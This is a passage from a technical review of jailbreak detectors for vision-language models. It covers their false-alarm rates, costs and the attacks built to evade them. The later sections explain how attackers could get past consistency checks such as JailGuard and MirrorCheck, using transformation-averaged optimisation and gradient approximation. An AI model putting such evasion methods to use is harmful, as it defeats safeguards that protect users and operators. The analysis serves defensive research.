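Fares and colleagues say they picked the threshold that maximises recall minus the false-positive rate, and they advise recalibrating it for each generator and encoder. Setting this threshold requires examples of attacks, whereas feature squeezing's threshold required only clean images.

The published rates don't fit that rule. For the fixed version, recall and the false-positive rate add up to 100%, within half a point, in all 48 reported pairs. This happens when the threshold is set so that the detector misses attacks at the same rate as it flags clean images. The ViT-B/32 result is also impossible under the stated rule, unless the calibration data looked very different from the test data. Its recall was 27 points below its false-positive rate, while a detector that never flags anything would have a difference of zero.

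With all five encoders, the fixed version caught 78% to 91% of attacks and flagged 9% to 22% of clean images. Its false-positive rate on Img2Prompt was 16.7% in the transfer test and 22.0% in the query test. If both tests used the same clean images, this difference means each attack had its own threshold, but a deployed detector would have to use a single threshold for all inputs.

### What the drawing costs

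On one workstation graphics card, the full check took about 15 seconds per image: 0.2 seconds for the description, 5 for the drawing and 10 for the comparison. Fares and colleagues say that cutting the generator from 50 steps to 10 reduces the total to 1.2 seconds, with little loss of accuracy. That figure seems to leave out the comparison, because the description and the faster drawing would take about 1.2 seconds by themselves. If the comparison still takes 10 seconds, the total would be about 11 seconds.

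### A jailbreak doesn't need a wrong description

*MirrorCheck* assumes an attacker who wants an incorrect caption or classification. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot wants a harmful answer, and an attack can produce one without the other.

| | Model describes the image correctly | Model describes the image wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is harmless** | Ordinary use: passes | Misdescription attack: flagged |
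| **Answer is harmful** | Jailbreak through readable text, a role or a scene: passes | Jailbreak whose pixels also spoil the description: flagged |

Many jailbreaks depend on the model understanding the image. FigStep fails if the model can't read the request, and Visual-RolePlay needs the model to recognise the dangerous character. If the model describes that character faithfully, the generator draws a similar one, so the similarity between the two images is high. With FigStep, an older generator such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 would probably draw a page of letter-like shapes. The encoder's similarity score between this and the original page might be high or low, but it would be much the same for a screenshot of a recipe.

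Fares and colleagues argue that an attacker trying to evade MirrorCheck must meet two conflicting requirements. The false caption has to differ a lot from the picture for the attack to be useful, but the image generated from that caption has to resemble the picture. This conflict doesn't arise in jailbreaking, because a jailbreaker doesn't need a false caption.

The user's text causes another problem. In a captioning test, the model's output already describes the image, but a chatbot's answer to "when is the rent due?" says too little about the image to redraw it, so the detector has to request a separate description. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* did this when it tested MirrorCheck, generating the captions with the model under test. If the request for a description leaves out the user's question, a photo of a weapon gets the same score whether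 the user asks which museum owns it or how to build it.

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) write in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* that image-based jailbreaks can place the harmful intent in the text, in the image or in the relationship between the two. They kept the harmful instruction the same and varied the image. On most of their five models, the instruction alone rarely worked, and adding an unrelated harmless image didn't help much, while attack images raised the success rate substantially. An automatic judge scored the answers, so the results depend on its reliability. MirrorCheck can detect intent in the relationship between text and image only if the attack also distorts the model's description of the image.

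### Tests on jailbreak images

*MirrorCheck* doesn't test its method on jailbreaks, so the evidence on how well it detects them comes from researchers who used it as a baseline for their own detectors. Liang and colleagues measured its AUROC on the same six attacks they used to test JailGuard and CIDER.

| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack: flowcharts | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
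| JOOD: inputs unlike those in safety training | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| HADES: readable text, a harmful picture and tuned noise | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| MML: the request scrambled across text and image | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| VAJM: the optimised images of Qi and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| UMK: image and text tuned together | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| **Average** | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The averages are close to 0.5, as one would expect if the models mostly describe jailbreak images about as well as harmless ones. The only strong result is 0.91, for optimised images on LLaVA, where the tuned pixels may have disrupted the model's description of the image as well as its refusal. The same kind of attack scored 0.35 on Qwen2.5-VL, so there the drawings tended to match their originals more closely for attack images than for harmless ones. The scores on flowcharts are slightly better than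 chance, but as with CIDER, harmless flowcharts might look just as suspicious, because text-to-image models draw them badly.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* classifies MirrorCheck as a detector that works only against optimisation-based attacks. Even that seems to overstate its performance, since three of its six scores on two such attacks, VAJM and UMK, are below 0.5.

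In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report much better figures for MirrorCheck, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86 on MM-SafetyBench images and 0.66 to 0.73 on FigStep images across three models. If these figures are right, redrawing the picture does help against typographic attacks.

There are reasons to doubt that comparing pictures produced those scores. Two of the test sets in *HiddenDetect* contain only text, so there is no picture to describe or redraw, yet MirrorCheck scored 0.59 to 0.79 on them. With all three models, it scored higher on FigStep's text-only prompts than on FigStep's images. MirrorCheck, CIDER and JailGuard also score within 0.02 of one another on every test set and model, which is strange because they measure such different things. Liang and colleagues' results are the better guide because they vary by attack and model in ways that the mechanism can partly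 explain.

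## False alarms on harmless inputs

JailGuard has a recall of 88%, but it also flags about one harmless image input in five. On a public service with few attackers, almost every input it flagged would be harmless.

### Working out the rates

The recall and precision that Zhang and colleagues report imply that JailGuard has a false-positive rate of about 20.7% on harmless image inputs. It caught 353 of the 400 image attacks, and those 353 made up 74.00% of everything it flagged. It therefore flagged about 477 inputs (353 / 0.74), including about 124 of the 600 harmless image inputs in the test set.

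The detector caught 3,444 text attacks at a precision of 80.58%, so it flagged about 4,274 text prompts in total. About 830 of those were harmless, which is 13.8% of the 6,000 harmless prompts in the test set. This matches the separate figure that 86.17% of harmless prompts passed.

ECSO, which prompts the model to judge whether an input is harmful, flagged about 29 of the same 600 harmless image inputs. JailGuard caught 2.6 times as many attacks as ECSO but raised more than four times as many false alarms. If JailGuard's errors were independent, a user who asked ten harmless questions about pictures would have a 90% chance of at least one refusal.

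### When attacks are rare

Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are attacks, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate. The precision is then

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Attacks made up 40% of the test set, probably a far larger share than on a real service. The table assumes 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs.

| Detector and inputs | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
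|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, images | 88 | 20,600 | 0.4% |
| JailGuard, text | 86 | 13,800 | 0.6% |
| ECSO, images | 34 | 4,800 | 0.7% |

If a person spent one minute checking each image input that JailGuard flagged, finding the 88 attacks would take about 345 hours. ECSO has a much lower false-positive rate, but this barely helps because it misses most of the attacks.

JailGuard's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one harmless input in 1,100, for half of its image flags to be right. A test with 600 harmless inputs can't confirm such a low rate, because even if a detector flagged none of them, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.5%.

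### Rates on more varied harmless inputs

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* tested detectors on harmless inputs from several sources, some with images and some text-only. The figures below show the false-positive rate, with recall in brackets. KCD and MCD are the paper's own detectors, which learn from examples of attacks. Their figures are averages over 20 training runs, using the model layer that gave the fewest false alarms.

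| Detector | LLaVA-v1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 35.3% (86.0%) | 51.9% (64.1%) |
| GradSafe | 64.9% (96.9%) | 44.7% (85.1%) |
| HiddenDetect | 16.8% (79.9%) | 37.3% (85.4%) |
| KCD | 10.1% (94.1%) | 17.8% (96.1%) |
| MCD | 15.2% (97.2%) | 24.2% (98.2%) |

JailGuard does badly here, partly because the harmless data is probably less familiar to the protected models than the images in JailGuard's original test. But a detector that flags 10% of harmless inputs would also overwhelm an operator with false alarms when attacks are rare.

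Liang and colleagues tested their detector on harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics. These questions scored close to ordinary harmless inputs and well below attacks. Liang and colleagues report no such test for JailGuard, CIDER or MirrorCheck.

### Why answers to harmless inputs disagree

**Questions with many good answers.** Zhang and colleagues blame most of JailGuard's false alarms on open-ended requests, such as the one for group-chat names.

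Their own error counts make this doubtful. They place these requests among the inputs that JailGuard gets wrong even when it uses a single mutator. That group has only about 411 text inputs and 18 image inputs, including missed attacks, so it can account for at most half of the 830 false alarms on text and 18 of the 124 on images. Some open-ended questions may also be among the remaining false alarms, because a model sometimes gives similar answers by luck.

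Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to mixing mutators, but random variation in the model's answers from one try to the next could produce much the same pattern. Each of the three image mutators in the mixture flagged about 18% of harmless images when used alone. If those flags fell at random, all three mutators would flag the same image only about 0.6% of the time, or three or four images in 600. Very few images would then look impossible to classify correctly, even if the mutators had no effect.

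Suppose a user asks which plant is in a photo, and the model gives the same name nine times out of ten. If the model answers eight times about the identical photo, there is a 57% chance that at least one answer gives a different name. Whether JailGuard flags the photo then depends on how much the wording of the odd answer differs from the rest.

**Blurred or ambiguous images.** *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* found that JailGuard raised many false alarms on VizWiz when it protected Qwen2.5-VL. VizWiz contains photos that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. Many of the photos are blurred, tilted or badly framed.

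The paper's main text attributes false alarms to rotation, which can change the model's answer. Its example, however, is a request to read a blurry CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated programs. The model read it as "takrth 1863" in one answer and "anrth 1863" in another, according to the paper, because it invented different characters each time. Removing rotation from the mixture of alterations would help with the tilted photos but not with the CAPTCHA.

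A larger difference in one of the answers that the paper doesn't show may have triggered the flag, rather than the misread letters. JailGuard's word vectors probably have no entry for a string like "takrth", so it would add nothing to the average, and the printed answers are otherwise almost identical.

**Changes that alter the meaning.** Some mutators change what the user asked. In a published example, Translation changed a sentence about a character who never says it "can't" do something to say that it never says "you can". It also turned "amoral" into "pool". If a user asks whether a medicine is safe without food and the translated copy drops "without", the model may correctly give the opposite answer. Synonym Replacement and Translation, which reword the prompt, had the highest false-positive rates of the text mutators.

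A model sometimes refuses a harmless question, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, because its wording sounds dangerous. JailGuard let through at least one such prompt, a request for a fake chat window, but Zhang and colleagues report that others cause false alarms.

Occasional refusals cause more false alarms when the detector sends the model eight altered copies of an input. The chance of at least one refusal in eight answers is 8% if the model refuses a question 1% of the time, and 34% if it refuses 5% of the time. A single refusal is usually enough for a flag, so a harmless question with alarming words passes only if the model answers every copy.

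### Setting the threshold for a fixed false-positive rate

An operator can collect harmless inputs, score them and set the threshold so that only a chosen share exceeds it, as feature squeezing did. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* suggests keeping this share below 1% for real services. This limits false alarms, but the detector may then catch very few jailbreaks.

Liang and colleagues measured recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. The figures are averages over their six attacks.

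| Detector | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| CIDER | 4.7% | 7.8% | 2.4% |
| MirrorCheck | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Liang and colleagues' detector | 48.7% | 76.4% | 71.7% |

Flagging a random 1% of inputs would catch about 1% of attacks, so JailGuard did worse than chance on two of the three models. With 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs, JailGuard would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch at most two attacks. Even the best detector in the table, which uses the model's internal states, caught none of the attacks that scramble the request across text and image.

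JailGuard still performed poorly under a looser limit on false alarms. Liang and colleagues also set each threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores on about 100 harmless inputs, which should flag roughly one harmless input in ten. JailGuard's average F1 scores on the three models were 0.078, 0.151 and 0.211. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, flagging a tenth of the inputs at random would give an F1 score of about 0.17.

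These thresholds are also imprecise. With 100 calibration inputs, the 90th percentile depends on the ten highest scores, and the true false-positive rate could easily be from 5% to 16%. Limiting false positives to 0.1% would require many thousands of harmless inputs. Those inputs would also have to resemble the service's traffic, since a threshold set on clear everyday photos would flag far more of the pictures in VizWiz.

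### Comparing with the unchanged input

The detector could also ask the model the original question several times, measure how much the answers diverge, and subtract that from the divergence among its answers to the altered copies. This should remove the disagreement caused by the model's own randomness. The scores below are invented.

| Input | Altered copies | Unchanged copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
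| Names for a group chat | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.002 |
| Attack that works every time until altered | 0.060 | 0.001 | 0.059 |
| Attack that works about half the time anyway | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.002 |

With the subtraction, the detector does not flag the harmless question and still flags the reliable attack. But it also misses the unreliable attack, which JailGuard currently catches because the model refuses some copies and answers others. If JailGuard catches many attacks this way, the subtraction would greatly reduce recall. It would also require more queries.

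The alteration itself can cause a false alarm on a harmless input. A model may read an upright letter the same way every time and misread it only when the detector has turned it sideways, so its responses to the original and altered images would differ greatly.

The operator could instead have the model always choose the most probable next word during the check, so that unchanged copies of an input would get nearly identical answers. But the user's answer would still come from random sampling, and could be harmful even if the most probable answer was a refusal.

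### Comparing refusal with compliance

A detector could ignore wording and record only whether the model refused or answered each altered copy of the input. Eight different lists of group names would then count as consistent, and so would the differing readings of the CAPTCHA.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, taking a majority vote on whether responses contained refusal words cut false alarms on text by about two thirds but also halved recall. Among 100,000 prompts with 100 attacks, this method would catch about 42 attacks and raise about 4,800 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

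Flagging a prompt if any of its eight answers contained a refusal would catch more attacks, but it would also flag more harmless prompts. A single answer picked at random contained a refusal phrase for 5.9% of harmless prompts, and the chance that at least one of eight answers contains one is probably much higher.

Refusal phrases are also an unreliable sign of refusal. A model may reply to a blurred photo with "I'm sorry, the text is too blurry to read". A keyword rule could wrongly count this as a refusal and bring back the false alarms on poor photos. A classifier trained to recognise refusals might avoid this, but it would still flag the harmless questions that the model sometimes refuses because of a sensitive word.

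### Sending flagged inputs to a second check

The system can pass each flagged input to another detector and block it only if that detector flags it too. One candidate is to ask GPT-3.5 whether the prompt is an attack. Used alone, this method caught slightly more text attacks than JailGuard but flagged 38% of harmless prompts.

If the second check's errors were independent of JailGuard's, the two together would catch about 76% of attacks and flag 5.2% of harmless prompts. With 100 attacks among 100,000 prompts, 1.4% of the blocked prompts would be attacks. A second check with the same recall that flagged only 1% of harmless prompts would raise this to about 35%, so the combination works well only if the second check rarely flags harmless prompts.

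Assuming that the two checks make mistakes independently is also optimistic. A model that reacts to alarming words, as GPT-3.5 did to "bullets" in the wine-list request, may also refuse some of the variants, and both checks would then make the same mistake.

A second check that examines the model's answers would work well for group names and CAPTCHAs, since those answers are plainly harmless. It would be less useful against prompt injection. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, injected text makes a spam filter respond to a lottery scam with "Not spam", an answer that looks harmless. When the model refuses every variant, the check would have to judge the input itself, because there is no harmful answer to find.

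Zhang and colleagues suggest an AI filter that recognises harmless prompts that are open-ended or sound alarming, and lets them through. They have not built one, and attackers could try to exploit it by making their requests look open-ended. The smuggling question from a supposed novelist, which got past JailGuard, already looks like an ordinary request for help with a story.

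## How many queries the check needs, and what they cost

JailGuard has the protected model answer eight altered copies of every input, so the operator pays for about nine answers each time a user asks one question. Nearly all of that money is spent on harmless inputs, because nearly all inputs are harmless. Using fewer copies costs less but catches fewer attacks, and using more raises more false alarms.

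### A simple model

Suppose that an alteration breaks an attack with probability $q$, and that an altered harmless input gets a deviating answer with probability $e$. If one odd answer among $N$ variants is enough for a flag, then

$$P(\text{attack missed}) = (1-q)^N, \qquad P(\text{false alarm}) = 1-(1-e)^N.$$

The table uses $q = 0.3$ and $e = 0.02$. Accuracy depends on the share of inputs that are attacks, which is set to 40% in the last column, as in JailGuard's test set.

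| Variants | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.0% | 4.0% | 78.0% |
| 4 | 24.0% | 7.8% | 85.7% |
| 6 | 11.8% | 11.4% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 14.9% | 88.7% |
| 14 | 0.7% | 24.6% | 84.9% |
| 32 | 0.001% | 47.6% | 71.4% |

These values of $q$ and $e$ are fairly close to JailGuard's. Its published recall and false-positive rate with eight variants fit $q \approx 0.22$ and $e \approx 0.018$ on text, and $q \approx 0.23$ and $e \approx 0.029$ on images.

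Accuracy peaks at seven variants in this model, but only because attacks are common in the mix. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, going from two variants to four catches 0.25 more attacks and flags 38 more harmless inputs per 1,000. At that attack rate, accuracy falls with every variant added, so an operator would have to choose $N$ by weighing missed attacks against false alarms instead of by accuracy.

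The model assumes that the variants of an input succeed or fail independently, and that every attack has the same $q$ and every harmless input the same $e$. Real inputs differ a lot. Suppose that half of the attacks have $q = 0.6$ and the other half, such as requests in large readable text, have $q = 0$. The average is still 0.3, but the detector misses 50% of attacks with either eight or 32 variants. False alarms level off in the same way. If a tenth of harmless inputs have $e = 0.2$ and the rest never get a deviating answer, the false-positive rate is 8.3% with eight variants and can never exceed 10%. Extra variants therefore probably raise both the detection rate and the false-positive rate by less than the table suggests.

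### JailGuard's results with 2 to 32 variants

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of variants from 2 to 32 on 1,000 text inputs and 200 image inputs. The recall of the default mixture of mutators rose from 60% to 100% on images and from 66.25% to 100% on text. For most mutators, accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 variants and then declined, as the simple model predicts. For Synonym Replacement and Translation, the text mutators with the most false alarms, adding variants could lower accuracy.

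JailGuard's recall rose more slowly with added variants than it would if all attacks were equally brittle. It missed 40% of image attacks with two variants. At that rate, it would miss about 2.6% with eight, but it missed 11.75% on the full image set. On text, the expected miss rate was 1.3% and the actual rate was 13.9%. Some attacks must be much less brittle than others.

The recall of 100% with 32 variants is limited evidence of how well the detector works. If the image sample kept the usual share of attacks, it had only about 80, and a detector with a true recall of 99% would catch all 80 about 45% of the time. Flagging every input would also give a recall of 100%, so the decline in accuracy matters.

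SmoothLLM did not benefit in the same way. Across the same range of copies, its best recall on text was 55.25%, lower than that of any JailGuard mutator at any number of variants. SmoothLLM takes a majority vote, so it detects an attack only if the attack fails on most copies. With $q = 0.3$, that happens 5.8% of the time with eight copies and about 0.5% of the time with 32. Extra copies therefore make a majority vote more likely to miss such an attack, although they help a detector that reacts to one odd answer.

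Zhang and colleagues recommend eight variants by default, and four to six when resources are short. They report that halving the number from eight to four lowers accuracy only slightly, from 88.7% to 85.7%, but raises the share of attacks missed from 5.8% to 24%.

### Tokens, seconds and memory

Each variant uses about 450 paid tokens, according to Zhang and colleagues, so a check with eight variants uses 3,600 to 4,000 tokens and costs about one US cent at GPT-3.5 prices. A service with a million prompts a day would pay roughly $10,000 a day. If 100 of 100,000 prompts were attacks, the check would cost about $1,000 and catch 86 of them, or about $12 per attack caught, excluding the cost of handling false alarms. Tuning is cheap by comparison, since the large-scale experiments used over 500 million paid tokens, which would cost about $1,300 at the same rate.

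One answer takes one to two seconds on average, so eight in a row would take 8 to 16 seconds. A developer who runs the model can instead process all eight in one batch. Zhang and colleagues estimate a delay of one to two seconds in that case, although they sent the variants as separate requests in their own experiments. The estimate is probably a little low, because a batch finishes only when its longest answer does. The developer could also add the original input to the batch and hold back its answer until the check is over, so that the user barely waits longer than usual.

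Running the variants as a batch takes extra memory instead of extra time. On MiniGPT-4, which uses 15.68 GB, each variant in the batch adds 0.49 GB. Eight variants add 3.95 GB, or 25.2%. At that rate, 32 variants would add about as much memory as the model itself uses.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, measured the delay and memory that 13 text guardrails (defences placed around a model) added to the open model Llama 3. Most added no more than about half a second. SmoothLLM was among them, even though it queries the model several times, and it added no GPU memory. Its delay is probably low because it shows the user the answer to one of its altered copies of the prompt, so it doesn't have to generate a separate answer. JailGuard can't save time this way without showing users answers to altered questions.

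Some defences can't batch their steps because each step needs the result of the one before. In its full form, ECSO has the model answer the question, evaluate its own answer, describe the image in words and then answer again. *DefenSee* (2025) timed several defences on 100 queries and reports that ECSO was the slowest because its steps run in sequence.

### Long answers, reasoning and tools

If an input has $L_{\text{in}}$ tokens and its answer has $L_{\text{out}}$, a check with $N$ queries uses about $N(L_{\text{in}} + L_{\text{out}})$ tokens. The figures below are invented and use $N = 8$.

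| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens | Tokens for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 150 | 300 | 3,600 |
| Question about a long document | 5,000 | 500 | 44,000 |
| Hard problem for a reasoning model | 500 | 8,000 | 68,000 |
| Agent that calls the model 20 times | 4,500 per call | 500 per call | 800,000 |

JailGuard's published cost matches the first row, so it is a poor guide to the cost for current reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Writing output also takes longer than reading input. *Latent-Lens* (2026), a paper on passing visual information between models, reports that a vision-language model took 1,523 milliseconds to write a 50-token description and 134 milliseconds for a single pass over the input. That is about 28 milliseconds per output token, so 8,000 tokens would take nearly four minutes. Batching the queries keeps the user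 from waiting eight times as long, but the operator still pays for every token.

Agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account, add two further problems. Any web page or email an agent reads could contain a prompt injection, so checking only the user's first request isn't enough. If each variant could use the real tools, the agent might also send the same email eight times. To avoid this, the operator would have to compare the actions the model proposes without carrying them out, or build a simulated copy of each tool.

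### Ways to spend less

The operator could save computation by cutting off each variant's answer after, say, 50 tokens, since models usually refuse in the first sentence. Most of the saving would come from harmless inputs. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) found that most defences for the open model LLaVA made harmful queries finish sooner, because refusals are short, while harmless queries generally took longer. But the cutoff would remove any harmful content that comes later, which would worsen JailGuard's weakness against attacks that make the model refuse first and then comply. A reasoning model might not reach its answer within 50 tokens.

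The detector could query one variant at a time and stop at the first odd answer. In the simple model, with a limit of eight variants, this takes an average of 3.1 queries for an attack and 7.5 for a harmless input. When almost all inputs are harmless, this saves about 7% of the queries, but the operator can no longer batch them. A user with a harmless question would wait 7 to 15 seconds.

Running the check on a smaller model is cheaper, but that model may react to an attack differently from the protected model. An attack tuned to the large model might fail on the small one for every variant, or the small model, having little safety training, might answer harmful requests every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the large model checks it. In standard speculative decoding, the large model rejects drafts it would not have written,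 so its answers stay the same and arrive faster. Zhang and colleagues also warn that small models may lack safety training, but this applies mainly if the drafts replace the large model's answers.

Small models may be better suited to judging inputs directly. *Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation* (2025) asked models of several sizes whether inputs to a robot were jailbreaks. The smallest Gemma 3 model was 98% to 100% accurate, slightly behind the larger ones, but much faster. Having the models reason first almost always increased the running time.

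A detector that uses less compute than JailGuard could screen all inputs and pass only the suspicious ones to JailGuard. If it passed on 20% of inputs, the model would generate an average of 1.6 extra answers per input instead of eight. If the system blocks only inputs that both detectors flag, their order doesn't affect which inputs are blocked, so the one that uses less compute should go first.

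*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) measured the time saved with a different pair of detectors. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was a separate pass in which the model judged whether the input was safe. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the separate pass took 95.8 milliseconds per input when it ran on every input. Running it only on inputs the probe had flagged cut the average to 19 to 23 milliseconds, which implies that the probe flagged roughly a fifth of inputs.

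The pair misses every attack that the first detector misses, so the first detector is its weak point. On images unlike those in its training data, the probe's recall was 41.3% on one safety benchmark and 29.9% on another, while the separate pass reached 52.9% and 55.8%. The benchmarks cover unsafe requests in general, so recall on jailbreaks may differ.

### Detectors that need a single pass

A model has to process the input once before it writes anything, and a detector can read its internal activations during that pass with almost no extra time or memory. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* timed its detectors on LLaVA, where the pass took 0.638 seconds. KCD added 0.026 seconds and MCD 0.036 seconds, at most 5.5% more, and the detectors used less than 0.015 GB of memory. They classify the input before the model writes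 the first word of its answer, so the model doesn't have to generate a reply to a blocked attack.

The cached probe in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* is even faster, at 0.234 milliseconds. The separate safety pass takes 45 milliseconds if it reuses the model's earlier computation on the image. JailGuard can't reuse that computation because each variant contains a different image.

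Other methods fall in between. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) describes a defence that runs a harmfulness detector alongside the model, which lengthened response times by 9.4% to 17.6% on five vision-language models. SafeProbing checks the model's state while it writes the answer. This made responses 12% to 36% slower, depending on how often it checked, according to *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026).

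| Check | Extra work | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, eight variants in a batch | Eight full answers | 1–2 s |
| SafeProbing | Repeated checks during the answer | 0.64–1.95 s |
| Harmfulness detector beside the model | One detector run | 0.13–0.27 s |
| Separate safety pass | One more pass over the input | 0.045–0.096 s |
| KCD and MCD | A small network and a distance calculation | 0.026–0.036 s |
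| Cached probe | A small classifier | 0.0002 s |

The rows come from different hardware, models and inputs, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The times reported in *SALLIE* (2026), which describes another detector that reads internal activations, also exclude the image encoder and data transfer. Methods for detecting false statements by language models show a similar gap in speed. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), detectors that read a text once took 53 to 198 milliseconds, while methods that sample several answers take seconds.

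JailGuard's extra queries don't lead to better detection in the tests that compare it with single-pass detectors. KCD and MCD have higher recall and fewer false alarms, although they must be retrained for each protected model. A fast detector can still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) presents a text detector that needs no extra pass. Its AUROC on Vicuna was between 0.79 and 0.86 on four kinds of attack, but fell to 0.48 against an attack designed with full knowledge of the detector.

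Detectors that read activations don't work on commercial models whose internals are hidden. JailGuard needs only the model's responses, and its text experiments used GPT-3.5 through the public interface. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists JailGuard as incompatible with such models, but this seems to be a mistake.

Their own detector, JailDAM, also works without access to the protected model's internals, and it never queries that model. It uses CLIP to turn the text and image into vectors, compares those with stored descriptions of unsafe content, and flags the input if an autoencoder trained on harmless examples reconstructs the resulting pattern badly. This makes it much cheaper than eight queries for a company without access to the model's internals, though it still raises false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of harmless input.

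## Attacks built to stay stable when the input is changed

Almost all detection rates so far come from static attacks. An attacker who knows about a consistency check can search for an input that passes it, as researchers did with feature squeezing and MagNet. The published tests of such attacks on JailGuard and MirrorCheck are small, and CIDER seems to have none.

### One more condition

Without a detector, a jailbreak input $x$ has to meet one condition, which is that the model gives it a harmful answer. A consistency check adds a second:

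$$f(x)\ \text{is harmful} \quad \text{and} \quad s(x) < \theta.$$

An attack has to keep different things stable depending on the detector. To evade JailGuard, it has to make the model comply with nearly all eight variants of the input. To evade CIDER, the image has to keep its similarity to the user's text after denoising, even if the denoised image no longer works as a jailbreak. To evade MirrorCheck, the model has to describe the image well enough for the picture redrawn from that description to resemble the original.

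An attack that evades this kind of detection must jailbreak the model and also keep its responses consistent when the input is altered. Fewer inputs meet both conditions than meet one, so the search takes more work. Researchers have to measure whether the extra work is small or prohibitive.

### Optimising over random changes

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted images that would still fool a classifier when someone photographed them from another angle or in different light. An ordinary attack raises the probability of the wrong class for a single image. Their method, expectation over transformation, raises the average over random changes $t$ drawn from a chosen set $T$:

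$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big].$$

A second term limits how different the picture looks. The optimiser estimates the average at each step from a sample of random changes.

The attack was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photos, with a random wrong class as the target for each. The changes were rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise. Under 1,000 fresh random changes per image, the classifier chose the attacker's class 96.4% of the time on average. Under the same changes, it chose the correct class for the unattacked photos only 70.0% of the time. By this measure the attack images were more stable than the clean ones, the reverse of what a consistency check assumes. The 70.0% figure somewhat understates the stability of the clean photos, because the classifier gets about 22% of ImageNet wrong even without these changes, and a photo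 that always gets the same wrong class is also stable.

The method targets almost exactly what JailGuard measures. Let $p_t$ be the chance that the model complies with a variant made by change $t$. If the detector draws $N$ variants independently, the chance that the model complies with all of them satisfies

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_t[p_t]\big)^N \ \ge\ \exp\big(N\,\mathbb{E}_t[\log p_t]\big).$$

Raising the average log-probability therefore raises the lower bound on the chance that the detector misses the attack. If the average is −0.05, the model complies with all eight variants at least 67% of the time.

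An adversarial image needs a larger perturbation to withstand a wider range of changes. Athalye and colleagues report that withstanding rotation, shifting and rescaling together takes a larger perturbation than withstanding only rotations of up to 30°. As with feature squeezing, the larger perturbation matters little to someone jailbreaking a chatbot.

Results on vision-language models are more mixed than the classifier result. The robot attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* mostly survived compression, but including compression in the optimisation raised the success rate of the agent attack in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* only to 41.3%. If an attack worked on each altered copy independently at that rate, it would succeed on all eight copies less than once in 1,000 tries. Neither attack was a jailbreak, so it remains unclear how stable an optimised jailbreak image can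 be.

Averaging over random changes takes little special skill to try. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a public toolkit for testing classifiers that includes this method as a ready-made component.

### Steps that have no usable gradient

Posterisation and feature squeezing round colours, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged and gives an optimiser no useful gradient. Attacks that rely on gradients then fail, which makes the defence look strong.

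Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that this strength is often illusory. Their technique runs the real operation when it computes the model's output, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. Many defences clean the image with some operation $g$ that returns nearly the same picture, so the simplest approximation treats $g$ as if it did nothing:

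$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

Each step is slightly wrong, but the steps are accurate enough on average for the search to succeed.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which their developers claimed could withstand attackers with full knowledge of them. Seven appeared strong because their gradients were unusable. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the distortion limits each defence's developers had set. One defence that transformed images before classifying them fell to 0% accuracy on ImageNet. A classifier trained on adversarial images kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

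JailGuard's posterisation and CIDER's denoiser return an image close to the input, so the simple approximation should work on them. MirrorCheck is harder to attack this way because the model turns the image into discrete words and a generator turns those words into a new picture. An attacker needs a trained substitute for the link between the model and the generator.

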